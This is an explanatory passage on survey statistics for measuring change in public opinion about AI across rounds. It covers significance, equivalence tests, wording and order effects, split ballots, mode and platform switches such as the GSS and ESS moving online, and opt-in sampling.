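Breaking the results down by age or politics multiplies the number of tests and shrinks the samples. Comparing four age groups on 60 statements takes 240 tests, and at the 5% significance level we should expect 12 false alarms if nothing has changed. Pew Research Center gives the example of a group that makes up 15% of a poll of 1,067 people. With 160 members, the group has a margin of error of about 8 points, which means about 11 points for a change between two polls.

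Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up six points from 73% in 2025. The rise was 13 points among adults under 30 and nine among those aged 45 to 59. Gallup singled out these two groups because they had moved the most, so part of the gap between the 13-point rise and the overall six is probably luck, through regression to the mean. The overall rise also depends on the starting point, and is four points if measured from the figure before 2025, which was 75%.

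To show that two groups changed differently, the organiser needs to test the difference between their changes. A common mistake is to infer it from a significant change in one group and no significant change in the other. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and fell from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If we assume 375 people in each group each time and a design effect of 2, the rise among liberals has a z-score of 3.7. The 20-point difference between the two groups' changes has a z-score of only 2.8, because it combines four sampling errors instead of two. That is still fairly strong evidence that the groups have diverged.

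### Data centres and the Annenberg survey

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 1,241 of the people who answered in the spring answered again in the summer, a retention rate of 93%. The researchers could therefore measure the change either by comparing the full samples as if they were separate or by averaging the changes in returning respondents' answers.

| Answer | Spring | Summer | Change between full samples (95% interval) | Change within people (95% interval) |
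|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |

The intervals for within-person change are about a quarter narrower, even though they are based on slightly fewer respondents. Chance can't plausibly explain the rise in opposition to data centres. Even the comparison of full samples gives a z-score of 4.8, which would still be clearly significant after a correction for 60 questions.

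The share of people who said they used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, with a z-score of about 3. It would be surprising if so many people had given up AI in four months. Some may use it less in the summer, or may no longer think of the search results and writing tools they use every day as AI. A test against chance can show that a result needs an explanation, but not which one is right.

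SSRS surveyed the summer sample in two separate portions, called replicates, with 652 people from June 16 to June 28 and 668 from July 7 to July 19. Comparing them provides a further check because it can show how much answers vary over a few weeks. If opposition to data centres swung widely between June and July, the rise since spring could be a short-term reaction to the news. But each replicate has a margin of about 5 points, so the two would have to differ by 7 points for the difference to be significant, and the comparison could miss a moderate swing.

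### Showing that nothing has changed

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) described views on regulation and on AI's national impact as unchanged. The changes were not statistically significant, but that does not establish that views stayed the same. The interval for the change in views on regulation between the full samples includes a seven-point rise, larger than the shift in the invented consultation.

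To claim that opinion has stayed stable, an organiser needs an equivalence test. The organiser first chooses the smallest change that would matter, say five points, ideally before seeing the data, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of at least that size and the other to rule out a fall of at least that size. At the 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

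In the within-person data, the 90% interval for the change in expecting a negative impact runs from about −4.5 to +1.7 points, so this opinion held steady by the five-point standard. It would fail that standard in the full-sample comparison, where the interval reaches −6.4. For the view that the government has done too little, the within-person interval runs from about 0.3 to 6.5, which fails the equivalence test and suggests a rise. Opinion on regulation may have moved by several points, but it would take a larger or later survey to find out.

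A developer that keeps a rule because "the public hasn't changed its mind" is relying on the claim that any change in opinion was small. A five-point equivalence test checks whether the true change is less than five points in either direction. With separate simple random samples of 1,000, the observed change would have to be smaller than about 1.3 points to pass, so many opinions that hadn't changed would still fail.

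### Errors outside the margin

Sampling error is only part of the total error in a survey. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018) measured the rest by comparing election results with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US races between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied. Intervals that should have contained the result for 95% of polls did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

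Some of this was extra scatter between polls, but much of it was bias shared by the polls of a given race, which averaged about 2 points in one direction or the other. Voters changing their minds late could explain part of the error, but Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found little difference between polls taken a month and a week before the election. However, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, warn that typical models of polling error are extremely sensitive to the time between poll and election.

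In a discussion on a statistics blog, *Survey Statistics* (2026), Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the study, agreed that doubling every margin of error should not become a general rule. Bias doesn't shrink as samples grow, so a careful small survey can be more accurate than a huge careless one. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote, a source of error that consultations on AI norms don't share. But pollsters can check their estimates against election results, while consultations have no equivalent check on, for example, the share of people who want a less paternalistic chatbot.

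For a trend, what matters is whether the bias stays the same. The expected squared error of a single result is its variance plus the square of its bias, as *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) explains. For a change between two rounds, the equivalent is:

**expected squared error of a change = variance of the difference + (second bias − first bias)²**

If both rounds overstate agreement by four points, perhaps because the wording invites it, the bias cancels out when measuring the change between them. Polls on data centres appear to show this. *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports a Politico/Public First poll in which opposition to building one within three miles of people's homes rose from 28% in January 2026 to 41% in July. The July figure is about 20 points below Annenberg's summer result, but Annenberg found a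 similar rise, of 12 points rather than 13. Whatever causes the gap between the two polls seems to have stayed fairly constant, and their agreement on the size of the rise is better evidence that it is real than either poll's p-value.

Errors that change between rounds don't cancel. Suppose each round of the invented consultation has its own independent bias, typically 1.5 points in either direction, because recruitment and fieldwork vary. These biases give the difference between rounds a standard error of 2.1 points, and sampling gives it one of 2.2. The combined standard error is 3.1 points, so z for the six-point rise drops from 2.7 to just under 2. Surveying 100,000 people in each round would reduce the sampling error to 0.2 points but would not reduce the 2.1 points from bias.

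## How far can wording, order and answer options move the result?

The share of Americans who say they view AI positively depends heavily on how pollsters ask. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026, Our World in Data) compares five US surveys from 2026. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the Pew Research Center and Gallup surveys, but 34% did in a Quinnipiac University poll that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose. In all five surveys, though, more people answered negatively than positively.

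The direction of opinion can therefore stay the same even when changes in wording shift the level of agreement by 20 points or more. This is a good reason to ask about an important norm in two or three different ways, because a rise in agreement under every wording can't be due to a single phrase.

The direction of a result can also change with the question. In October 2025, a company that uses an AI interviewer asked 500 US adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. According to Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. The samples differed, and a useful product is easier to like than the spread of AI through daily life. The October question also invited people to agree with a favourable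 statement.

Two polls from September 2026 show how easily a difference between questions can be mistaken for a trend. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what AI companies should do. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the share in the AP-NORC poll who said AI was developing too quickly. But AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and gave safety as the reason for the strictest option.

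Comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the polls also differ in other ways. To isolate it, researchers use a split ballot, which randomly assigns each respondent one of two versions of a question.

### The middle answer and "not sure"

There is no fixed rule for converting a poll result with a middle answer into one without it, because the questions differ in other ways too. If Pew's middle group split evenly, its 52% negative and 9% positive would become about 71% and 28%. Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* seems to support an even split. It offered voters no middle answer, and 71% called AI "a big threat" or "concerning", while 29% called it "intriguing" or "exciting". But Quinnipiac's September poll found 53% expecting more harm and 34% more good, with 13% giving no opinion. To get close to that result, about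 two-thirds of Pew's middle group would have to move to the positive side and hardly anyone to the negative side.

Leaving the middle group out of a report can also mislead. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% said the risks were greater and 14% said the benefits were greater. A report with only the last two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one but omit the largest group.

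Some researchers prefer to leave out neutral answers because they let people avoid the effort of deciding. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites this argument for using a four-point scale with no midpoint. However, people in the middle may be torn, and forcing a choice would hide that. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57% of those who expected AI's impact to be equally positive and negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 47% of those who expected a somewhat positive impact and 79% of those who expected a somewhat negative one. The middle group therefore seems to lie between the other two.

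An explicit "not sure" option can also attract many people. Blue Rose Research (2026) found 18% optimistic about AI's long-term impact, 39% pessimistic and 29% not sure. If an organiser removed that option in the next round, optimism and pessimism could both rise without anyone changing their view.

### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a tendency called acquiescence bias. Researchers measure it by giving half the respondents a statement and the other half its negation. Suppose 54% of the first group agree that an AI system should help with a legal request it thinks is bad for the user. Without this bias, about 46% of the second group would agree that it should not help. If 52% do, the two figures add up to 106%, which is six points too many. Assuming the bias inflates both figures equally, the balanced estimate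 of support for helping is 51%.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed a 2020 experiment on true-or-false claims about politics, in which the gap between the two versions was about 15 points. They repeated the experiment in August 2025 and found a 12-point gap on the same survey platform, but only a 5-point gap on a higher-quality panel. Statements about moral norms may produce a different amount of bias, because people can't be ignorant of a norm in the way they can of a news story.

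If half of each gap inflates agreement with the original statement, switching from the first panel to the second between rounds would by itself lower measured agreement by about 3.4 points. Cruz and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between two opposing statements. Where an agree-or-disagree format is unavoidable, they suggest randomly assigning the two versions.

### Forbidding, allowing and the question before

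Written rules for AI models contain both prohibitions and permissions, and asking whether to forbid something can produce different survey results from asking whether to allow it. In a split ballot that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 46% of Americans said the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether it should allow them, 62% said no. Evidently, some people would neither allow nor forbid the speeches. Bregje Holleman, who analysed many experiments of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that both versions measure the same attitude and that the difference arises when people translate it into a yes or a no.

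The preceding question can have an even larger effect. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. The share saying yes was 37% when this question came first and 73% when it followed one about American reporters in the Soviet Union, presumably because it then seemed fair to treat both sides the same.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found 55% tolerance when the question came first and 75% when it came second. Those figures were 18 and two points higher, respectively, than in 1948. Perhaps more people in 1980 thought of fairness without a reminder. A trend measured with the same question order in both rounds therefore may not appear with a different order.

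In its February 2026 questionnaire, Pew Research Center randomised the order of two questions about confidence in the government and in companies. It also reversed many answer lists for some respondents, and recorded which order each respondent saw. Randomising stops one order from deciding the result and lets researchers measure the difference between orders, though it doesn't remove order effects.

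### Gains, losses and labels

In the best-known framing experiment, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of students when it was described as saving 200 people, but by only 22% when it was described as letting 400 die. A replication project in 2014 found the effect again in 36 samples, at about half its original size.

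A consultation could easily change its framing between rounds by accident. One round might describe a cautious chatbot as sparing 200 of 600 users from a bad decision, and the next might describe it as letting the other 400 make one.

The name used for the technology can also affect answers. Two experiments in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) found that the label given to automated decision-making systems affected both the properties people attributed to them, such as complexity, and evaluations of them, such as trust. In two preregistered studies, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) found that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot". Dreksler and colleagues describe a 2018 survey that asked which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, where the choice of term made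 little difference. That question was about classification, so it doesn't contradict the finding that labels affect evaluations. Separately, even a constant label can change meaning as the technology changes.

### What a framing effect says about people's views

These effects may occur because people have no settled view, so small cues decide their answers. *Effect of Contextual Information on Survey Response* (2022) provides some support for this. The study asked about four topics that few people think about and randomly added neutral, positive or negative information to the questions, or none. Any added information raised support, and negative information raised it by an average of 6 points. Negative information seems unlikely to raise support among people who weigh it. Respondents may just have found a proposal more credible when it came with an explanation.

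A new wording may instead give people something different to judge. In 2025 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tested two statements in the second round of its Pulse survey. One put AI ethics ahead of more speculative dangers, while the other only expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. Average agreement was 1.0 with the first and 1.4 with the second, on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement with the second was also more closely correlated with believing that AI poses significant danger. Many people apparently worried about both kinds of harm and, without contradicting themselves, were reluctant to rank them.

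Tversky and Kahneman treated the two descriptions in the disease problem as equivalent, so a consistent person should make the same choice under both. But David Mandel argued in 2014 that people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, and he found that the framing effect disappeared when the description included the word "exactly".

When two wordings of a question get different results, a retest can help show why. If people have no settled view, many should change their answers when they see the same wording again a week later, and a developer shouldn't treat either result as much of a mandate. If the wordings raise different considerations, answers to each version should be fairly stable even though the results differ between versions. Both results are then informative, and the developer needs to decide which question matches the rule it is writing.

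### Asking half the sample the old question

YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults in April 2023 that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, then asked whether they supported one. Support was 69%. Critics objected that the question gave only one side. Later that month YouGov randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the question, and support was 58% with no introduction, 61% with the original one, and 60% with arguments from both sides. The original introduction therefore made a difference of 3 points in the randomized comparison. Comparing the 58% with the earlier 69% would suggest 11 points, but 8 of those are the gap between two polls with the same wording, so something other than wording must explain them.

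Similar results from different questions don't show that opinion is stable, either. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour in 2025, close to YouGov's original figure. But Verasight asked about a pause that would last until stronger regulations were in place and would cover systems that outperform humans at most tasks.

Suppose participants in the invented consultation ask whether the statement about legal requests applies to children. For the second round, the organisers reword the statement to say that an AI system should help "an adult" with a legal request even if it thinks the choice is bad for the user. Agreement rises from 54% to 60%. If everyone in that round saw the new version, the organisers can't tell how much of the rise came from the added words.

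Now suppose that the organisers give the new version to a random 500 people and the old one to the other 500. Agreement is 60% with the new wording and 55% with the old:

**wording effect = 60 − 55 = 5 points**

**change under the old wording = 55 − 54 = 1 point**

The wording therefore accounts for five of the six points. The two halves answered at the same time and, apart from the wording, differ only by chance, so news events or a change in recruitment can't explain the gap between them.

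These estimates come from small groups. The wording effect has a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from −1 to 11. The one-point change since the first round has an interval from about −4 to +6. The data support wording as the main explanation, but they are also compatible with no wording effect and a real rise of six points. The following table shows how other ways of dividing the second round would affect precision, assuming 1,000 people in the first round and simple random samples.

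| Old wording / new wording | Standard error of the trend | Standard error of the wording effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 2.2 points | Cannot be estimated |
| 800 / 200 | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 500 / 500 | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |

An uneven split protects the trend but gives a less precise estimate of the new wording's effect. Estimating that effect to within two points would take about 4,700 people per version. Showing everyone both versions would take fewer people, but they might try to make their second answer consistent with their first.

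### Keeping a flawed question

Improving a question makes its results no longer comparable with those from earlier rounds, so organisers often keep wordings they no longer like. That can be reasonable, because a constant bias cancels out when rounds are compared.

Some wording flaws also make change hard to measure. GovAI, a research centre, followed up a question from a 2017 European survey about whether AI needs careful management. By 2023, agreement had risen by almost four points to 92%, leaving little room for further growth. The share of Europeans who "totally" agreed rose much more, from 53% to 68%, so the question could still show change in the strength of agreement. But it didn't ask people to weigh careful management against anything they might have to give up. Quinnipiac's question on independent safety standards did include a trade-off, "even if it slows down AI development",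 and 86% still supported them.

Pew changed its question about excitement and concern after the first round in 2021, removing a short definition and replacing "artificial intelligence computer programs" with "artificial intelligence (AI)". The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 under the old wording, then 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023 under the new wording. The change of wording therefore can't explain the rise between 2022 and 2023. The stability between 2021 and 2022 is harder to interpret without a split ballot, because a wording effect could have hidden a real change in the opposite direction.

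Dreksler and colleagues recommend keeping a core of consistent questions and rotating others in as new issues arise. When a core question has to change, a split ballot can link the old series to the new one, as a bridging study does when a survey changes platform. In the invented consultation, the organisers could add five points to the first round's 54% and compare later results with 59%. The uncertainty in those five points would affect every comparison between the old and new wordings. Even with 1,000 people answering the new wording in round three, the standard error of the change since round one would be 3.8 points, compared with 2.2 if the wording had never changed.

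Adding "an adult" is probably worth that drawback, because a developer may well want different rules for adults and children. The organisers could split the sample again in the third round, both to reduce the error in the average wording effect from 3.1 points to 2.2 and to check roughly whether the effect is constant. If the effect changes as much as the order effect did between 1948 and 1980, no single correction can join the two series, and the organisers should treat the new wording as the start of a new trend.

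## What happens to a trend when the survey moves to a new mode or platform?

Changing the mode in which people answer a consultation can disrupt its trend, even if the question wording stays the same. The resulting difference in answers is called a mode effect. Organisers usually switch modes for practical reasons. In *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*, Hsu (2024) reports that the University of Michigan's Surveys of Consumers needed more than 90 calls and three hours of interviewer time for each completed phone interview.

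A mode effect has two parts. The new mode may attract different people (a selection effect), and the same people may answer differently in it (a measurement effect). Suppose a consultation moves from phone interviews to a website, and agreement that an AI system should help with a legal request rises from 54% to 60%. Some older people may have dropped out because they don't like filling in forms online. Other respondents may find it easier to say online than to an interviewer that people should be left to make their own mistakes. The public may also have changed its mind between rounds. A before-and-after comparison shows only the combined effect of these changes.

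### The General Social Survey goes online

The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked American opinion since 1972. Until 2018 its interviewers asked most of the questions in person. NORC, the research organisation that runs the survey, explains in *What's New in 2022* that in-person interviews also have mode effects, but that these were consistent from year to year. They therefore did little harm to the trends. In 2021 the pandemic forced the survey online, and 88% of respondents answered on the web.

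Religion appeared to collapse. According to AEI's *Faith After the Pandemic* (2023), the share of Americans with no religious affiliation was 23% in the 2018 survey and 29% in 2021. Fewer people took the Bible literally, prayed frequently or had a strong affiliation. These measures had previously been steady or declined only slightly, and then they "fell off a cliff", as the sociologist Michael Hout put it in Christian Today's *Did faith fall off a cliff during COVID?*

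Hout, Landon Schnabel and Sean Bock suspected that the drop in measured religiosity came from the survey itself. Schnabel attributed it to the move online, and Religion Watch's *Current Research* reports that the response rate had fallen to 17%. According to AEI's summary, the team found a selection effect, in which some religious people had become less likely to answer online surveys. Americans could have been as devout as before, even though the sample missed more of the devout.

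Interviewers returned in 2022, and their results fit this explanation. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports that 29% of people chose "word of God" to describe the Bible in 2018, as did 30% of those who spoke to an interviewer in 2022. Among web respondents in 2021 and 2022 who saw the same answer options, only 22% chose it. This doesn't prove that literal belief held steady, because less religious people may have chosen the web in 2022 and left the interviewed group more devout than the country.

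Conrad and Hackett (2026) have no doubt that religiously unaffiliated populations have grown in many countries this century, but they argue in *How Measurement Changes Can Exaggerate the Growth of Religious "Nones"* that changes in measurement have sometimes exaggerated the growth.

### An experiment on the order of modes

In 2022 NORC randomly assigned households to one of two sequences. One began with an in-person interview and then offered a web questionnaire to people who hadn't responded. The other began with the web questionnaire, and interviewers then followed up with about a fifth of the nonrespondents. *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) compared 614 answer options from 177 questions. Before the follow-up, 30% of the options differed significantly between the two groups. With the follow-up included, fewer than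 4% did, about what chance would produce.

This is good evidence that the order of modes matters little, but weaker evidence that the mode itself doesn't matter, because people in both groups answered in a mix of modes. In the web-first group 60% answered on the web, compared with 28% in the other group. If answering on the web raised agreement by 6 points, the groups would differ by only 0.32 × 6, or about 2 points. For results near 50%, the standard error of that difference is at least 1.7 points, so the experiment could easily miss it. Two mixed designs can also produce similar results that differ from those of the 2018 in-person survey.

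NORC repeated the experiment in 2024. In *What's New in 2024*, it asks researchers to warn readers that changes in 2021, 2022 and 2024 may reflect real change, new methods, or both, and advises against analysing one mode alone. The official weights make the whole sample resemble the population, but they don't do this for the web respondents or the interviewed respondents separately.

*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* proposes survey weights and uses them to compare answers from 2022 and 2024 with the 2016–2018 results. On 70% of 143 attitude questions, answers given to interviewers were closer to the earlier results than web answers were. The pattern persisted after demographic adjustment, so age, education and similar traits can't fully explain it. But the closer answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because if public opinion really has changed, the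 mode that shows the larger change may be the better one. An analyst who keeps only the interviewed respondents to protect the trend could remove part of a real shift.

### Which answers depend on the mode

NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* identified 23 of 163 questions as likely to be sensitive to mode after demographic adjustment, and another 21 as needing further investigation. Web respondents reported less confidence in medicine, education and Congress, and they chose the ends of the scale more often on several questions about government spending. Among the moral questions, extramarital sex was one of the 23 and some abortion questions were among the 21, but premarital sex, homosexuality and the death penalty were in neither group. An organiser therefore can't tell from the topic alone which statements a change of mode will affect.

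Some differences between survey modes come from which answer options respondents can see. GSS interviewers ask whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful, and they record "it depends" only if someone volunteers it. A web survey must either show that answer or leave it out. Sparkman and colleagues report an experiment that randomly assigned web respondents to one version or the other for this and several other questions.

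| How people answered | Most people can be trusted | It depends | Marijuana should be legal | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer, 2018 | 33.9% | 4.6% | 59.0% | 6.9% |
| Interviewer, 2022 | 26.2% | 9.0% | 67.8% | 6.2% |
| Web, extra answer hidden, 2021–22 | 34.5% | 0.2% | 74.6% | 0.2% |
| Web, extra answer shown, 2021–22 | 17.6% | 37.6% | 61.7% | 17.5% |

Support for legal marijuana rose by either 16 points or 3 points after 2018, depending on which web version of the survey we compare. If we leave out people with no opinion, support is 75% in both web versions, up from 63% in 2018. For the question about trust, leaving out people who answered "it depends" doesn't remove the difference. Among those who picked a side, 35% trusted others when the website hid that answer and 28% when it showed it, so the option must have drawn disproportionately from people who would otherwise have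 said they trust others.

Other features of a web page matter less. Showing several abortion questions together in a grid, instead of one per screen, produced no differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### What happened in Europe

Because of the pandemic, some countries replaced interviewers with web and paper questionnaires in the tenth round of the European Social Survey (ESS), while others kept them. *Comparison of ESS rounds 9 and 10* (Lugtig, 2024) compares eight countries that switched with 20 that didn't. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in other people fell by 0.51 points in the countries that switched and by 0.06 in the others. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the switch accounts for the 0.45-point difference.

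Across 108 questions, the average shift was 0.11 standard deviations in the countries that switched and 0.04 in those that kept interviewers. Most shifts were small, but some of the largest concerned moral attitudes. The share agreeing that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish rose from 72% to 81% in the countries that switched. That is a shift of 0.34 standard deviations, while no question moved by more than 0.13 in the countries that kept interviewers, so the switch may explain much of what would otherwise look like rapid liberalisation. Correlations between questions hardly changed, so the switch is a bigger problem for tracking a percentage than for studying which attitudes go together.

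Comparing countries doesn't separate selection from measurement, so Lugtig (2024), in *ESS round 10 mode experiments in Great Britain and Finland*, used data from both countries, where the organisers had randomly assigned people to an interviewer or to self-completion during the same period. The median difference between the modes was 0.12 standard deviations. Matching respondents on seven characteristics, including age, education and internet access, removed only about 7% of the mode effect on average.

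The other 93% may not all be due to measurement, because matching removes only the selection that those seven characteristics capture. People who let an interviewer into their home may be more trusting than others of the same age and education. Randomly assigning people to a mode doesn't solve this, because they can still refuse to take part after being assigned. Researchers can isolate the effect of measurement by recruiting people before assigning the mode, or by interviewing the same people again in the other mode.

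Switching modes sometimes does little harm to a trend. In *Effects of Mode and Transitioning to a Mixed-Mode (Web/Phone) Design*, Hu, Freedman and Kamens (2025) studied an experiment in which half of a sample of American caregivers could answer by web or phone and the other half only by phone. After matching, 10% of the 223 questions differed by mode, but only 3% differed between the two designs, partly because 44% of the people with a choice used the phone.

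Organisers of a global consultation also need to know whether the same correction works everywhere. Lugtig found that the largest effects were fairly consistent across countries, and Vishkin and Bkheet (2025) reach a similar conclusion for 29 countries in *Effects of survey administration mode on response profiles are predictable*. However, in *You Get How You Ask For*, Verdoes analysed over 15,000 respondents in 13 countries from the twelfth round and found that the themes most affected differed by country. This evidence is stronger because that round assigned modes at random, and it suggests that organisers should check the correction in each large country.

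### Questionnaires, Polis, dialogues and chatbots

Most consultations on AI norms already take place online, so they rarely switch from human interviewers to an online format. But they use different platforms. Collective Constitutional AI ran on Polis, an open-source website where people vote on short statements, many of them written by other participants. Global Dialogues uses Remesh, where participants answer a moderator's questions and vote on one another's replies. In other projects, a chatbot interviews participants.

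| Format | What people respond to | Others' views | What the organiser counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Usually the same list for everyone | Hidden | The share choosing each answer |
| Polis | A different selection for each person | Visible in the statements, and sometimes in a map of opinion groups | Agree, disagree and pass votes, overall and by opinion group |
| Moderated online dialogue | The moderator's questions and some of the other replies | Visible | Votes, plus software estimates of votes people didn't cast |
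| Chatbot interview | Shared opening questions, then individual follow-ups | Usually hidden | Replies sorted into categories |

On Polis, people vote on as many statements as they like, and software helps choose which one comes next. The result for a statement can therefore change even if the participants are the same, because different people may answer it. Suppose 70% of daily AI users and 50% of everyone else agree with the statement about legal requests. If 20% of participants are daily users and everyone answers, agreement will be 54%. If the statement mainly reaches people who keep voting, and half of those who answer it are daily users, agreement will be 60%.

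Seeing other people's views could persuade participants or pressure them to conform. The discussions studied by Anthis and colleagues changed people's views, but the study compared different ways of deliberating rather than comparing deliberation with a plain questionnaire.

How votes are counted can matter as much. If 480 people agree with a statement on Polis, 400 disagree and 120 pass, agreement is 48% of all votes but 55% of the votes that took a side. An organiser could bring the 48% closer to the figure from an earlier questionnaire by leaving out the passes, but the GSS question about trust suggests that people who pass may not come evenly from both sides.

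No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to these four formats and asked them about the same AI norms. Studies of interviewers and websites are only a partial substitute. It isn't clear, for example, whether people answer a chatbot more as they would a person or a form. Organisers who change platform therefore need to measure the effect themselves.

### Running the old and new methods together

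Researchers can measure the effect of a switch with a bridging study, which runs both methods side by side. The Michigan survey ran a web version alongside its phone interviews for seven years before switching in 2024. Hsu reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions of its main index over time, so they rose and fell together, though not necessarily at the same level. The web version of another index, on current conditions, was consistently lower than the phone version.

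Michigan raised the share of web interviews from 25% in April to 100% in July, without correcting each question for the difference between modes. This avoids a sudden jump but leaves the whole difference in the series. If web answers were 6 points lower, the index would appear to fall by 1.5 points a month for four months. That may be tolerable in a monthly survey whose users know about the transition, but a consultation with a year between rounds would gain little from a gradual switch.

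According to the European Social Survey's *Data Collection*, round 12 randomly splits each country's sample between interviews and self-completion, and round 13 will use self-completion only.

A consultation can do the same when it changes platform. The organisers should assign people to the old or new platform before inviting them, so that the comparison includes both selection and measurement. Later rounds will contain both effects, so both belong in the correction. They then calculate an offset for each statement:

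**offset = result on the new platform − result on the old platform**

**adjusted change = later result on the new platform − offset − first result on the old platform**

Suppose agreement is 54% in the first round, on the old platform. In the second round, 1,000 people use each platform. Agreement is 55% on the old one and 61% on the new one, an offset of 6 points. In the third round, everyone uses the new platform and agreement is 66%. The raw rise since the first round is 12 points, and subtracting the offset gives an adjusted rise of 6 points.

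As with a wording effect, the error in the offset has to go into the trend:

**standard error of the adjusted change = √(variance of the first result + variance of the offset + variance of the later result)**

With 1,000 people in each sample, the standard error of the adjusted rise is 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 12. Without the correction, the organisers would have reported a 12-point rise with a standard error of 2.2. A larger third round would help only a little, because the error in the offset would remain. If 4,000 people had used each platform in the bridging study, the standard error of the adjusted rise would have been 2.4 points.

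Running both platforms again in a later round will show whether the offset is constant. In the Michigan survey, the offset for one question was far from constant. The share of respondents who expected their income to stay the same ranged from 22% to 29% by phone and from 18% to 62% on the web. No single offset could join those two series, so Hsu advises readers to interpret the trends before and after the switch separately.

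Organisers should declare a similar break when the offset is unstable or too imprecise to be useful. They must declare one if they closed the old platform before running it alongside the new one. They can still compare later rounds on the new platform with one another, but they can't tell how much opinion moved during the switch.

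## Are comparable people, or people at all, answering each round?

Most consultations on AI norms use opt-in samples, which consist of volunteers, and the mix of volunteers can change between rounds even if the platform and questions stay the same. Some answers may also come from people who never read the questions, or from software.

### How an opt-in sample comes together

Companies that sell opt-in samples find people through online advertisements, email lists and websites where anyone can sign up to take surveys for money. One survey often draws on several sources. For a poll of roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries, Ipsos (2026) combined its own online panels, other companies' panels, and river sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing other websites. If one supplier runs short before the next round and another fills the gap, the organiser may get different people even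 after placing the same order.

Researchers then weight the volunteers to resemble the population. They don't know how likely each person was to sign up, so they typically start by counting everyone equally, then adjust the weights until each group's share of the sample matches its share of the population. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, matched a Pew Research Center opt-in sample to census figures for age, gender, education, race and region. This works if the volunteers in each group think like the people in that group who didn't volunteer. That is doubtful for questions about AI, because people who do paid tasks online may well use AI more than others of the same age and education.

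As in the Polis example, agreement with the statement about legal requests will rise from 54% to 60% if daily AI users grow from 20% of the sample to 50%. Weighting by age and education may barely change this, but weighting by AI use would correct it. Each daily user in the second round would count as 0.4 of a person and everyone else as 1.6, which would bring agreement back to 54% but introduce a design effect of 1.36.

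To weight by AI use, the organisers need to have asked about it and to know the current number of daily users in the population. If half the population really had become daily users, 60% would be the right answer, and weighting to the old 20% would erase a real change in public opinion.

### A very small correlation

The error caused by self-selection has an exact formula, which comes from the statistician Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*:

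**error = correlation between taking part and opinion × √((1 − f) / f) × SD**

Here f is the share of the population that answered, and SD is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. The correlation is positive if people who agree are more likely to take part than people who don't, and zero if both are equally likely.

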